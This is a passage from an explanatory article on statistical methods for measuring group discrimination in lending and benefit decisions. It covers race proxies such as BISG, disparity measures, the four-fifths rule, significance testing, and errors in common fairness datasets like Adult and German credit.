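Assigning people to the likeliest group now overstates the gap, because it treats every northerner as deprived and rates are low in the north. Chen, Kallus and three co-authors set out these conditions in 2019, according to Xin and colleagues. Differences between areas tend to raise the estimated gap, which probably explains why several mortgage studies found that BISG overstated racial gaps. Differences within areas can raise or lower it.

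Some auditors assign a group only to people whose probability of belonging to it passes a threshold, and drop the rest. With a threshold of 80%, no applicant in the lender's data would be labelled deprived, since the highest probability is 70%. Chen and colleagues found that these estimates are highly sensitive to the threshold, which the analyst chooses more or less arbitrarily.

### Tests against reported race

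Fisher and colleagues at the company Stratyfy tested the methods on 54,248 mortgage applications from the Los Angeles area in 2023. The data include race but not surnames, so they drew a surname for each applicant at random from those common in the applicant's group, and repeated this 10,000 times. The grant rate for black applicants was 86.9% of the rate for white applicants. Weighting with ordinary BISG estimated this ratio with a root-mean-square error of 10.6 percentage points. Fitting a line, with starting shares for each group adjusted to the applicants' incomes, reduced the error to 2.2 points. Weighting, thresholds and assigning each applicant to the most likely group all underestimated the gap.

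The test somewhat favours the fitted line, because a randomly drawn surname can affect the lender's decision only through race, as the method assumes. In a separate simulation, Fisher and colleagues let one area directly raise or lower the chance of approval. Fitting a line became less accurate than the simpler methods when that effect reached about 30 points. They suggest using surnames alone where location may directly affect decisions, although this makes the estimates noisier.

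Weighting also understated a gap in real small-business lending. Fisher and colleagues cite a study of loan applications on the online marketplace Lendio between 2017 and 2019. The estimated approval gap was 1.4 points using BISG with weighting and 2.3 points when the researchers estimated race from images. The image-based figure is also an estimate, though presumably a more accurate one.

Xin and colleagues found the opposite error in car insurance. They took 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who state their race when they register, and gave each the average premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. They then used first name, surname and place to assign each voter to the most likely racial group. Of the voters labelled black, 74% had described themselves as black. But the method labelled only 65% of self-described black voters as black, and 32% as white.

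Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters' when measured by reported race. Mixing up the groups would alone have shrunk this gap to $1.71, but the estimated labels gave $3.42. The labeling errors were larger in ZIP codes whose racial make-up differed most from the state's, and they were correlated with differences in premiums that race did not explain. Controlling for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment reduced the gap to $1.74 with reported race and $2.27 with estimated race, so the estimate was still too high. Because the premiums vary only by ZIP code, age and sex, the data resemble the second row of the table above, where assigning people to their likeliest group exaggerates the gap. Insurers' and lenders' decisions about individuals may not follow that pattern.

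Labeling each person with their likeliest group also makes a result look more certain than it is. In the main simulation in *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (Kurbucz, 2026), the confidence interval from these labels was 39% narrower than the correct one and contained the true value 1% of the time. More data does not help, because it narrows the interval around the wrong figure.

### Bounds instead of a single estimate

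An analyst who sees a grant rate of 56% in the north and 68% in the south cannot tell whether the lender treats the groups or the areas differently. These rates fit a Disc of 20 points if it treats the groups differently and 7.5 points if it treats the areas differently. Kallus, Mao and Zhou showed in 2022 that, in general, proxies alone determine only a range that contains the gap without further assumptions.

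The lender made 280 loans in the north, which had only 150 favoured applicants, so between 130 and 280 of those loans went to deprived applicants. In the south, deprived applicants received between 0 and 50 loans. Across both regions, they received between 130 and 330 loans from 400 applications, so Disc lies between −34 and +49 points.

Such a range is valid but too wide to be of much use. A better proxy would narrow it. If the probabilities were 95% for 400 applicants and about 3% for the other 600, the same lender's Disc would lie between 10 and 27 points, enough to establish that the favoured community does better. Assumptions can also narrow the range. If the analyst assumes that deprived applicants never do better than favoured applicants from the same area, the lower end of the first range rises from −34 to 7.5 points, which is the weighting estimate. Critics can then dispute the assumption,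 which a single estimate would have hidden.

### Voluntary surveys and statistical linkage

Where the law allows it, asking people directly avoids the errors of BISG. A lender or agency can invite past applicants to state their ethnic origin in a voluntary survey and keep the answers separate from the decisions on their applications. But the people who answer may differ from those who don't.

If half of the invented lender's successful applicants reply but only a quarter of the rejected ones do, the survey will contain 100 granted and 50 rejected applicants from the deprived community, and 210 granted and 45 rejected from the favoured one. The grant rates will then be 67% and 82%, and Disc will be about 16 points instead of 20. The lender knows the response rates among granted and rejected applicants, so it can restore the original table by counting each reply from a granted applicant twice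 and each reply from a rejected applicant four times. The correction fails if, say, rejected applicants from the deprived community are less willing to reply than other rejected applicants, and the lender cannot detect this from its own data.

Even a small survey can help to check a proxy, by showing what probabilities BISG gives to people whose group is known.

The other method is to link the agency's records with those of a body that already holds the information, usually a national statistics office. The agency sends a list of applicants and their outcomes. The office matches it with the population register, counts the granted and rejected people in each group, and returns only the totals, so the agency gets DG, DR, FG and FR without learning anyone's origin. A Dutch audit of checks on student grants used this method. Xin and colleagues also recommend such trusted third parties, which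 the British government has explored, as a more reliable alternative to proxies in many cases.

Linkage also has limits. A register may hold country of birth but not ethnic origin, and the agency has to accept the office's categories. Small counts can expose individuals. If the agency sent a list of 100 people and then the same list without one of them, the change in the totals would reveal that person's group. Offices therefore round or withhold small numbers, which makes it hard to study small subgroups. In the EU, being able to use linkage may also limit an agency's rights under Article 4a. If anonymous totals are enough to detect the bias, the agency will struggle to show that it needs special-category data on individuals.

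### Measuring how far a feature acts as a proxy

A surname or address can indicate a person's group, whether an auditor or a lender's classifier uses it. Lenders therefore want to know which of a classifier's features (the attributes it uses) act as proxies for group membership, but there is no agreed way to measure this.

In the law article *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, Fagan (2025) defines a proxy as a variable that loses predictive power when the characteristic it stands in for is added to the model. In an invented example, a bank predicts default from a change of last name and the number of joint bank accounts. Both lose all their predictive power when a statistician adds marital status, so they were only stand-ins for divorce. Fagan proposes adding up a model's reliance on such variables to get its "total proxy power". If two models predict equally well,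 the one with less proxy power is the fairer choice.

This measure depends on what the model predicts, so the same feature may be a proxy in one task and not in another. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, judges the feature alone. The method divides its values into regions, for example ten equal slices of the applicants ranked by income, and finds the region with the highest share of group members. The feature counts as a proxy if that share reaches a threshold:

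T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of all applicants. B, the strength of evidence the analyst requires, is how many times more common the region must be among members than among non-members. For a group that makes up 20% of applicants and B = 19, the threshold is about 83%. Under a fixed threshold of 95%, a group that makes up 50% of applicants would need a B of 19, but a group that makes up 3% would need about 614, so proxies for small minorities would rarely be caught. The area in the BISG example, which contains 4% of one population and 1% of the other, has a B of 4.

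The method looks for the most revealing region because an average can hide it. In one of Sharma's artificial datasets, group members were concentrated in a narrow band of a feature's values. They made up 86% of the most revealing region, above the 83% threshold, although the correlation between the feature and the group was only 0.02. On the Adult dataset, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for men and "wife" for women. In Californian census data, it flagged the lowest level of education as a proxy for the group "some other race", but only at B = 3, where the share was at least 29% against a threshold of 28%.

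Using estimated group membership weakens the test. If the estimate is 0.9 for every member and 0.1 for everyone else, a region that is really 95% members appears to be 86%. Sharma compensates by lowering the threshold, using a sample of people whose group is known. This correction fails when the feature being tested is also an input to the estimate, so an analyst cannot use it to test ZIP codes with BISG, which estimates group membership partly from location.

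Sharma works for Upstart, an AI-based lending marketplace that funded the research and has patents pending on some of the methods. The company has a commercial interest in the second half of the paper, which describes how to adjust flagged features so that lenders can keep them in their models. The lender chooses B, and a high value lets more features pass the test. The test examines one feature at a time, so several features that each pass can still reveal a person's group when combined.

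## Comparing grant and rejection rates

Once every applicant has a recorded or estimated group, the grant-rate difference is only one of several ways to turn the four counts into a single number. An analyst can also divide one rate by the other, or compare odds. The invented lender granted 200 of 400 applications from the deprived community and 420 of 600 from the favoured one, which gives these results:

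| Measure | Formula | Invented lender | Value with no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant-rate difference (Disc) | FG/(FG + FR) − DG/(DG + DR) | 0.20 | 0 |
| Grant-rate ratio | DG/(DG + DR) ÷ FG/(FG + FR) | 0.71 | 1 |
| Rejection-rate ratio | DR/(DG + DR) ÷ FR/(FG + FR) | 1.67 | 1 |
| Odds ratio | (FG × DR)/(FR × DG) | 2.33 | 1 |

A grant-rate ratio of 0.71 means that deprived applicants were 71% as likely as favoured applicants to get a loan. The rejection-rate ratio for the same decisions is 1.67, which means that the lender rejected deprived applicants 1.67 times as often. The odds of a loan are the number of grants divided by the number of rejections. These odds were 7/3 for favoured applicants and 1 for deprived applicants, so the odds ratio is 2.33.

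Readers can easily mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of chances. Here the odds ratio is 2.33, but favoured applicants were 1.4 times as likely to get a loan (70% against 50%). The odds ratio is larger because it equals 1.4 multiplied by the ratio of rejection rates, 1.67 (50% against 30%). In *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, Žliobaitė (2015) attributes the odds ratio's popularity to its convenient link with logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, whose coefficients translate directly into odds ratios.

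The survey also covers the area under the curve (AUC), which works for outcomes with many values, such as interest rates. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen favoured applicant gets a better outcome than a randomly chosen deprived one, counting ties as half. When the only outcomes are granted and rejected, AUC equals 0.5 + Disc/2, so it gives no information beyond Disc. For the invented lender, AUC is 0.60.

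### The number of swaps

A gap can also be expressed as the number of swapped decisions needed to close it. Kamiran and Calders' figure for the invented lender is 48 swaps. Each swap turns one deprived applicant's rejection into a grant, which raises that community's grant rate by 1/400, and one favoured applicant's grant into a rejection, which lowers the other community's rate by 1/600. A swap therefore narrows the gap by 1/400 + 1/600 = 1/240, so closing a gap of 0.20 takes 0.20 × 240 = 48 swaps.

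Unlike the other measures, the number of swaps grows with the number of applicants. A lender with the same rates and ten times as many applicants would need 480 swaps. The count also assumes a fixed number of loans. A lender that can fund more loans could instead approve 80 more deprived applicants, raising their grant rate to 70% without rejecting anyone else. The assumption is a poor fit for a benefits agency that has to pay everyone who qualifies, because its number of grants isn't fixed.

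### The four-fifths rule

The grant-rate ratio owes much of its prominence to an American rule for employers. In August 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice issued common guidelines on hiring and promotion, *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* (EEOC, 1978). The rule is set out in the Code of Federal Regulations (EEOC, 2024). If the selection rate of a race, sex or ethnic group is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate, federal enforcement agencies will generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. The employer then has to show that the selection procedure is a valid guide to job performance, or justify it in another lawful way.

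The agencies' explanatory notes, the EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, give an example with four groups. An employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The other groups' rates are 85%, 80% and 75% of the white rate, so the rule indicates adverse impact only for American Indians. The invented lender's ratio of 0.71 would also fail, although the guidelines cover employment decisions and not loans. Sixteen swaps would raise the ratio to 0.80, with rates of 54% and 67%. The lender could therefore pass the rule with a third of the swaps that parity requires, leaving a gap of 13 points.

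According to the same notes, the four-fifths figure is a rule of thumb for directing the agencies' attention to serious discrepancies, not a legal definition. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant both statistically and in practice, and a larger one may not count if it depends on a few people. In one of the agencies' examples, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants (20%) and 3 of 20 black applicants (15%). The ratio is 75%, but hiring one more black applicant in place of a white one would make the black rate higher, so the agencies would not act on these numbers alone. Making the rates exactly equal would take 0.05 × 20 × 80 / 100 = 0.8 of such a replacement.

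Courts do not decide cases by the four-fifths rule either. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) explains that a plaintiff must compare the affected people with a relevant population, using a suitable statistical test, and show that the employer's practice caused the disparity. It argues that computer scientists have mistaken one part of the law for the whole. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) reports that courts prefer tests of statistical significance. Some papers nevertheless treat the rule as the legal test. Žliobaitė wrote that US courts consider decisions discriminatory when the ratio is below 80%, and *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) still calls the rule the dominant legal test for adverse impact in the United States.

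The rule is losing its official standing. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on the law, concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026). Title VII itself still provides for disparate-impact liability. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) noted in July that private plaintiffs and state agencies could still enforce that liability after a rescission, and that the EEOC did not expect to change how other agencies use the guidelines.

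### A formal version of the rule

Computer scientists also use the rule, largely because of Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014). *Certifying and removing disparate impact* defines a dataset as having disparate impact if the minority's grant rate divided by the majority's is 0.8 or less. This is slightly stricter than the agencies' rule of thumb, because a ratio of exactly 80%, like that of the Hispanic applicants, would fail. Feldman and colleagues acknowledged that the Supreme Court had resisted a rigid formula, that an employer can defend a disparity as a business necessity, and that their test does not account for statistical significance.

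Their main result connects the ratio with how much a decision reveals about a person's group. Suppose that someone sees only the invented lender's decisions, and guesses that everyone with a loan is favoured and everyone without one is deprived. The guess is wrong for 50% of the deprived community and 30% of the favoured one. The average of these two figures, called the balanced error rate, is 40%, whereas guessing at random would give 50%. Feldman and colleagues show that a ratio of exactly 0.8 corresponds to a balanced error rate of

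1/2 − β/8

where β is the deprived community's grant rate. For the lender this is 43.75%. Its actual 40% is lower, which means that the decisions separate the groups more sharply than the rule allows.

This lets an auditor test data before anyone has built a classifier. If no program can predict people's group from their other attributes with a balanced error rate below the limit, then no classifier that relies on those attributes will fail the rule. The guarantee weakens as β falls, because the limit approaches 50%, the error rate of random guessing. Feldman and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this by interviewing many people from the protected group without hiring them, which lowers β and makes discrimination harder to detect.

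The balanced error rate of this simple guess is (1 − Disc)/2. Under the four-fifths rule, the largest gap in grant rates that passes is a quarter of the deprived community's grant rate. That is 12.5 percentage points when the deprived community's rate is 50%, and 1 point when it is 4%. When it is above 80%, every gap passes, because failing would require the favoured community's rate to exceed 100%.

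### Rare outcomes

The ratios can therefore disagree sharply with the difference, and with one another, when nearly everyone or hardly anyone gets the good outcome. These three lenders all have a Disc of 20 points:

| Favoured grant rate | Deprived grant rate | Grant-rate ratio | Rejection-rate ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75% | 0.79 | 5.00 | 6.33 |
| 70% | 50% | 0.71 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
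| 25% | 5% | 0.20 | 1.27 | 6.33 |

The generous lender in the top row almost passes the four-fifths rule, yet it rejects deprived applicants five times as often as favoured ones. The strict lender in the bottom row rejects most applicants in both groups, at rates that look similar, but favoured applicants are five times as likely as deprived ones to get a loan.

Checks for benefit fraud are an extreme case, because an agency usually flags only a small share of claimants. Suppose that it flags 2% of the deprived community and 1% of the favoured one. The flag ratio is 2, so deprived claimants face twice the risk of an investigation. But the ratio of the shares who get the good outcome, not being flagged, is 98/99, or 0.99, which easily passes the four-fifths rule. The agency would pass even if it flagged 15% of one group and nobody in the other. The rule was designed for hiring, where success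 is often the rarer outcome, and it can't detect this kind of disparity.

The agencies behind the rule knew about the problem. In their notes, they describe a hypothetical employer that rejects anyone with an arrest record. This would exclude 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of other white people, so the selection rates would be 90% and 96%, a ratio of about 94%. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the figures are nationwide and Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified.

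A ratio can also exaggerate a gap when the outcome is rare. If the agency flagged 2 people in 10,000 from one community and 1 in 10,000 from the other, the flag ratio would still be 2, but the rates would differ by 1 in 10,000. For a rare outcome, the two rates are more informative than any single measure of the gap, and readers can use them to calculate all such measures.

### The normalised difference

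Another response to rare outcomes is to ask how large the gap could have been. The invented lender made 620 loans. If it had favoured one side as far as possible, all 600 favoured applicants would have got a loan and the deprived community would have received the remaining 20, a rate of 5%. The largest possible gap was therefore 95 points, and the actual 20 points are 21% of it. Žliobaitė calls this share the normalised difference:

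δ = Disc / min( P(granted)/P(favoured), P(rejected)/P(deprived) )

Here P is a share of all applicants. For the lender, the two terms in the denominator are 0.62/0.60 = 1.03 and 0.38/0.40 = 0.95, so the denominator is the smaller one, 0.95. The three lenders in the table above have the same Disc, but their normalised differences are, from top to bottom, 0.62, 0.21 and 0.71. In the fraud check, the communities are of equal size and the agency flags 1.5% of all claimants. If all the flagged claimants had been in the deprived community, its flag rate would have been 3% and the gap 3 points. The actual gap of 1 point is a third of that.

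Žliobaitė tested the measures on artificial data with a known level of discrimination. Each dataset had 10,000 people with random scores. In a chosen share of the records, the program rearranged the group labels so that favoured people held the highest scores, and that share was the true level of discrimination. Averaged over 100 runs, the normalised difference matched the true level across different group sizes and grant rates. The plain difference could badly understate discrimination. When 90% of people were in the deprived group and 90% got the good outcome, it was close to zero even when discrimination was nearly as bad as possible. The ratios overstated discrimination at low grant rates, rising steeply even when the data contained almost none.

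On this evidence, Žliobaitė recommends the normalised difference in general, accepts the plain difference for data with balanced groups and outcomes, and advises against ratios. The test somewhat favours the normalised difference, because it defines full discrimination as complete separation of the groups, which is also when that measure reaches 1. Žliobaitė also rejects mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, partly because it doesn't show which group does better. For the invented lender, mutual information is about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and few people would recognise that as a 20-point gap.

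The normalised difference takes the number of grants as given, although that number may be part of the complaint, for example when an agency flags far too many people. It is also harder to explain to a claimant than the plain difference. The formula fits only gaps that disadvantage the deprived community. If the invented lender had preferred deprived applicants as strongly as possible, all 400 would have got loans along with 220 of the 600 favoured applicants, and the gap would have been 63 points. For this lender, an analyst with a negative Disc should therefore divide by 63 instead of 95.

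### Testing whether a gap is due to chance

The invented lender's records contain a gap of exactly 20 points. Chance matters when the analyst wants to know whether the lender's way of deciding produces such a gap, or whether the year's applications happened to fall out that way. The two-proportion test starts from the null hypothesis that both communities have the same chance of a loan. It divides Disc by its standard error, σ, which is a measure of how much Disc would typically vary by luck:

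z = Disc / σ, where σ = √( p_F(1 − p_F)/F + p_D(1 − p_D)/D )

Here p_F and p_D are the two grant rates. For the lender, σ = √(0.21/600 + 0.25/400) = 0.031 and z is 6.4. If the null hypothesis were true, z would fall outside −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time, and analysts usually call such a result statistically significant. A value at least as far from zero as 6.4 would occur less than once in a billion times.

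The same standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of Disc ± 1.96σ, or about 14 to 26 points. Intervals computed this way contain the true gap in 95% of samples. The calculation assumes that the decisions are independent. If a few loan officers with their own habits made many of them, the real uncertainty would be larger.

With a tenth of the applicants, the grant rates would be 20 out of 40 and 42 out of 60. Disc would still be 20 points, but the interval would run from about 1 to 39. The z-value would be 2.0, just past the limit for significance, and the result would depend on the choice of test. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible tables directly instead of using the bell curve, gives a p-value of about 0.06, which is not significant. With one more grant in the first group and one fewer in the second, z would fall to 1.6.

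Ratios need intervals as well. With all 1,000 applications, the lender's grant-rate ratio of 0.71 has an interval from 0.64 to just under 0.80, so the data barely exclude a ratio of 0.80, which would pass the four-fifths rule. With 100 applications, the interval runs from 0.50 to 1.01, so the lender might be granting applications from both groups at the same rate.

### Significance and severity

Statistical significance depends on the number of applicants as well as on the size of the gap. If 40% of applicants are deprived and the overall grant rate is 62%, as at the invented lender, the smallest gap that reaches significance is:

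| Applicants | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|
| 100 | 19 points |
| 1,000 | 6 points |
| 10,000 | 1.9 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2 points |

A bank with a million applications and grant rates of 62.1% and 61.8% would have a z-value of 3, well beyond the limit, and a grant-rate ratio above 0.99. Luck would be an unlikely explanation for the gap, but the high z-value wouldn't make the gap any more serious. Žliobaitė makes a comparison with medicine, where a treatment that shortens flu by ten minutes may have a real effect that no patient would notice, but adds that an effect of that size might still matter in discrimination. Even a tiny gap can affect many people when a decision applies to millions. Closing the gap at this bank would take 720 swaps.

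In a small sample, a large real difference may not be statistically significant. If a lender's process produces a 20-point gap but the lender handles only 100 applications a year, the result would be significant in only about half of all years. In the other years, an analyst might wrongly conclude that there was no gap. The EEOC's notes explain that the agency relies mainly on the four-fifths rule because a significance test is likely to miss even a large real difference when an employer selects few people.

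Disparities are harder to detect in small samples when the outcome is rare. If an agency has 1,000 claimants in each of two communities and flags 2% of one and 1% of the other, it flags 20 people and 10 people. The z-value is 1.8, so the difference is not statistically significant, even though the risk of investigation is twice as high in one community. With 10,000 claimants in each community, the same rates give a z-value of 5.8. An agency that publishes flag rates for a single small office could easily miss a disparity that its national figures would reveal.

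### Uncertainty in small groups

Researchers often report measures of discrimination as single numbers without an uncertainty interval. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) objects that these numbers are noisy estimates from finite samples, and that the usual remedies each solve only part of the problem. Some earlier work on intersecting groups, such as older migrant women, tests for differences but relies on approximations that hold only for large samples. For example, if a group has three applicants and all of them get loans, the standard error formula gives zero, even though three cases are too few to establish the group's grant rate. The paper proposes a test that adapts to group size and covers statistical parity among other measures. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) includes the same test in a longer work.

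The bootstrap is a common way to get intervals without a formula for each measure. The analyst resamples the original records at random, so that some people appear several times and others not at all, and recalculates the measure. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of methods for correcting bias in an early warning system that its vendor controls, did this 5,000 times for each combination of method, attribute, group and measure, and published 216 intervals. The study singles out people of unknown gender because the test data included only 42 of them. For a group of that size and a rate near 50%, the ordinary formula gives a margin of about 15 percentage points either way.

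These intervals cover only the uncertainty from testing on a limited number of people. *Fairness Theatre* kept each method's learned settings fixed, so the intervals do not include the variation from training on different data. The bootstrap also cannot measure the uncertainty for the group of three successful applicants, because every new sample drawn from them has a grant rate of 100%.

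## Measuring discrimination in recorded data

For a labelled dataset, Kamiran and Calders define Disc as the proportion of the favoured community with good labels minus the proportion of the deprived community with good labels. This formula is the same whatever the label records, so a 20-point gap means something different if the label is a loan officer's refusal than if it is a missed repayment or a low income.

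### Income as a label

Researchers on discrimination in automated decisions use the Adult dataset more than any other, but its label records whether a person's income is above $50,000, not a decision about that person. The gap of 19.45 percentage points between the sexes compares 32,650 men with 16,192 women, by Kamiran and Calders' count. Zhang and Ntoutsi also applied the formula to Census, a larger file with 299,285 records and the same kind of income label, and got 7.63 points. The two files cover different samples, and a difference in percentage points can shrink simply because fewer people of either sex have the good label, so the lower figure doesn't show that the sexes were more equal in Census.

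Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, traced where the Adult records came from. In March 1994 interviewers for the US Current Population Survey asked people about their work, education, family and income. In 1996 Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker donated an extract to a public archive to test how well learning programs could predict who earned more than $50,000. These incomes depended on hours, occupation and schooling, on choices within families and on the decisions of thousands of employers, rather than on anyone granting or refusing an application. Some of those employers probably paid women less for the same work, but the file doesn't identify employers, so the 19.45 points cannot be traced to anyone's conduct.

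The gap also depends on the cut-off. Disc would be close to zero at a cut-off of $1, because nearly everyone would have the good label, and at $10 million, because almost no one would. Fabris and colleagues call the $50,000 cut-off arbitrary and high for 1994, and say that the accuracy and fairness of classifiers are very sensitive to it. They add that about 7% of the records have missing values and that people tend to under-report their income in household surveys.

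Papers on lending use the Adult file anyway. *Debiasing Credit Scoring using Evolutionary Algorithms* (Kingsman, 2021) lists Adult among the "credit datasets", together with a Portuguese bank's marketing records. In those records, the good outcome is that a customer signed up for a term deposit. Customers make that choice themselves, so a gap between age groups mostly reflects who wanted the product.

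### Decisions, outcomes and judgements

A label in a credit or benefit record is usually a past decision (such as approved or refused), a later outcome (such as repaid or defaulted), or a human judgement (such as a finding of fraud).

A gap in past decisions means that one community fared worse with a particular institution. Discrimination produces it directly if loan officers demand a higher income from deprived applicants than from others. But the gap can also appear when officers treat everyone alike, for example if deprived applicants ask for larger loans relative to their income. (Their lower incomes may in turn result from discrimination by employers, which the lender's records cannot reveal.)

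A gap of zero does not prove fair treatment either, because it can hide opposite gaps in subgroups, including subgroups not defined by a sensitive attribute. *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with income as the label, in which 20% of women (10 of 50) and 20% of men (15 of 75) have high incomes. In one employment sector, however, 31% of women and 9% of men have high incomes, and in the other, 5% of women and 29% of men do. Similarly, a bank could show no overall gap despite large, opposite gaps at its two branches.

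Repayment labels describe what borrowers did after the lender had decided. A gap in these labels means that one community's borrowers repaid less often, which may have nothing to do with the lender, as when a factory closes in a town where most of that community works. Past discrimination can also cause the gap. A lender that charges deprived borrowers more interest makes their instalments harder to pay, and then records the defaults as evidence that these borrowers are riskier. Discrimination in selecting borrowers can instead make the deprived community's repayment record look better than the favoured one's.

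Judgement labels record what an official concluded about someone, usually after a choice about whom to examine. Kamiran and Calders describe a survey of hospital patients with vague questions, such as whether the patient is anxious. If one researcher diagnoses anxiety more readily than the others and covers most hospitals around Eindhoven, people there will seem more anxious than people elsewhere. When researchers or officials each deal with different communities, differences in how they judge appear in the data as differences between the communities. The choice of whom to examine can also create gaps. If 5% of claimants in each community break the rules, but an agency investigates a random 20% of deprived claimants and 10% of favoured ones, it will find fraud in 1% of the deprived claimants and 0.5% of the favoured ones. A gap would also appear with unbiased checks if one community broke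 the rules more often.

The COMPAS data on American defendants have the same weakness. Fabris and colleagues point out that the label for reoffending records a new arrest, which depends on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. A measure computed on such labels may therefore be wrong, and by different amounts for different groups.

### Missing outcomes of rejected applicants

A lender learns whether someone repays only by lending to them, so records with repayment labels leave out every rejected applicant. This omission alone can reverse the sign of a measured gap between groups.

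Suppose that the invented lender's two communities are equally creditworthy. Half of the applicants in each are strong and 90% of them would repay. The other half are weak and 55% would repay. The lender grants loans to all the strong applicants in both communities. It rejects every weak applicant from the deprived community but accepts 120 of the 300 weak applicants from the favoured one. These are the familiar 200 loans out of 400 applications and 420 out of 600:

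| | Applicants | Loans | Repaid | Recorded repayment rate | Rate if all had got loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprived community | 400 | 200 | 180 | 90% | 72.5% |
| Favoured community | 600 | 420 | 336 | 80% | 72.5% |

Disc on the decisions is 20 points, due here entirely to a double standard. Disc on the repayment labels is −10 points, so someone who saw only the repayment file might conclude that the favoured community was treated worse. The deprived borrowers repaid at a higher rate because the lender held them to a higher standard when deciding whom to approve.

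The file alone can't establish that this is what happened, because it would look the same if the 200 rejected deprived applicants had all been people without any income, whom any lender would have turned down. Without assumptions about the rejected applicants, the share of all deprived applicants who would repay could be anything from 45% (if none of the rejected would) to 95% (if all of them would). For the favoured community the range is 56% to 86%, so Disc for all applicants lies between −39 and +41 points. The lender could narrow this range by granting a few loans at random to people it would normally reject, which costs money, or by finding out how rejected applicants fared with other lenders, which covers only people whom another lender accepted.

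### The German credit data

The German credit dataset, the best-known public file on lending, covers only people who got loans. Its 1,000 records come from a regional bank in southern Germany and date from 1973 to 1975. According to Fabris and colleagues, the label records whether the borrower paid every instalment on time. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) mistakenly describes the bad label as "credit denial" and reports higher denial rates among younger applicants.

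The bank's bad credits are also over-represented, because whoever drew the sample wanted the two classes to be closer in size. A Disc computed on the German data therefore does not measure the gap among the bank's customers. Suppose that 4% of the bank's deprived borrowers and 2% of its favoured borrowers defaulted, a difference of 2 points. If the sample includes bad credits at ten times the rate of good ones, the default rates become 29% and 17%, a difference of more than 12 points. The odds ratio is 2.04 both before and after, which makes it the safer measure for this kind of file.

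Worse, the documentation that researchers relied on for decades has the wrong codes. It reverses the codes for foreign workers, for instance, so that fewer than 5% of the borrowers appear to be German. Sex shares a column with marital status, and one value covers married, separated or divorced women as well as single men, so analysts cannot reliably tell which borrowers were women. Ulrike Grömping corrected the codes in 2019 in a new version called South German Credit, but many researchers kept extracting sex from the old one. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) split the column into "marital status" and "sex" and treated sex as a protected attribute. Fabris and colleagues consider such experiments noisy at best.

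Age is recorded separately and avoids that problem, but researchers can still mix up the labels. The original file has 700 good risks and 300 bad ones. Kingsman's table gives 700 bad and 300 good. It also puts only 194 of the 1,000 borrowers between the ages of 25 and 60, and the other 806 outside that range, which is hardly believable for a bank's borrowers. Both sets of labels appear to be reversed, and switching them back gives the right-hand column:

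| | As published | With both labels switched |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 25 to 60 | 71 of 194 good (36.6%) | 577 of 806 good (71.6%) |
| Under 25 or over 60 | 229 of 806 good (28.4%) | 123 of 194 good (63.4%) |
| Disc | 8.2 points | 8.2 points |

The gap comes out the same because each error reverses its sign and the two cancel out. Kingsman's other tables seem to contain only one error each, which leaves the gap reversed. In the table on sex, the 690 men and 310 women seem to be labelled correctly and only the credit classes are reversed, so women appear to be the better risks by 7.5 points, and Kingsman remarks on a bias against men. With the classes corrected, men are ahead by 7.5 points, though the division by sex in this file is of doubtful value. In the table on the Portuguese bank, the age groups look reversed, since it puts fewer than 5% of customers between 25 and 60. It shows customers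 in this range signing up more often, by 24 points. If the groups are switched, the younger and older customers signed up more often.

The Disc for age gave no sign that the classes were reversed, but checking the totals against the source would have revealed it in a minute.

### How widely researchers still use these files

Researchers still use the German credit data. Fabris and colleagues searched 558 articles published between 2014 and mid-2021 and found 118 that used Adult, 81 that used COMPAS and 35 that used German credit. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025), which covers a different set of studies, counted 48 for Adult, 37 for German credit and 30 for COMPAS. Two papers from January 2026 also test on the German data. *FairRF* (2026) uses them in one experiment because they include two sensitive attributes, and *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026)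 groups the borrowers by whether they are between 25 and 60.

*Representation Fidelity* (2026) gives reasons beyond habit for using the German data. It builds a new collection of loan applicants' self-descriptions on top of them, and chose them over Adult and COMPAS because they have a single real-world task and a manageable number of clearly coded features. It acknowledges the file's age and excess of bad credits, but considers them less of a concern for checking whether a record represents a person faithfully than for credit scoring. That seems a fair defence of using the data to test a method, but it would not support a claim about how banks treat people.

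The corrected version, South German Credit, hasn't replaced the original. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025), a collection of datasets for fairness research, includes it alongside three versions of the original.

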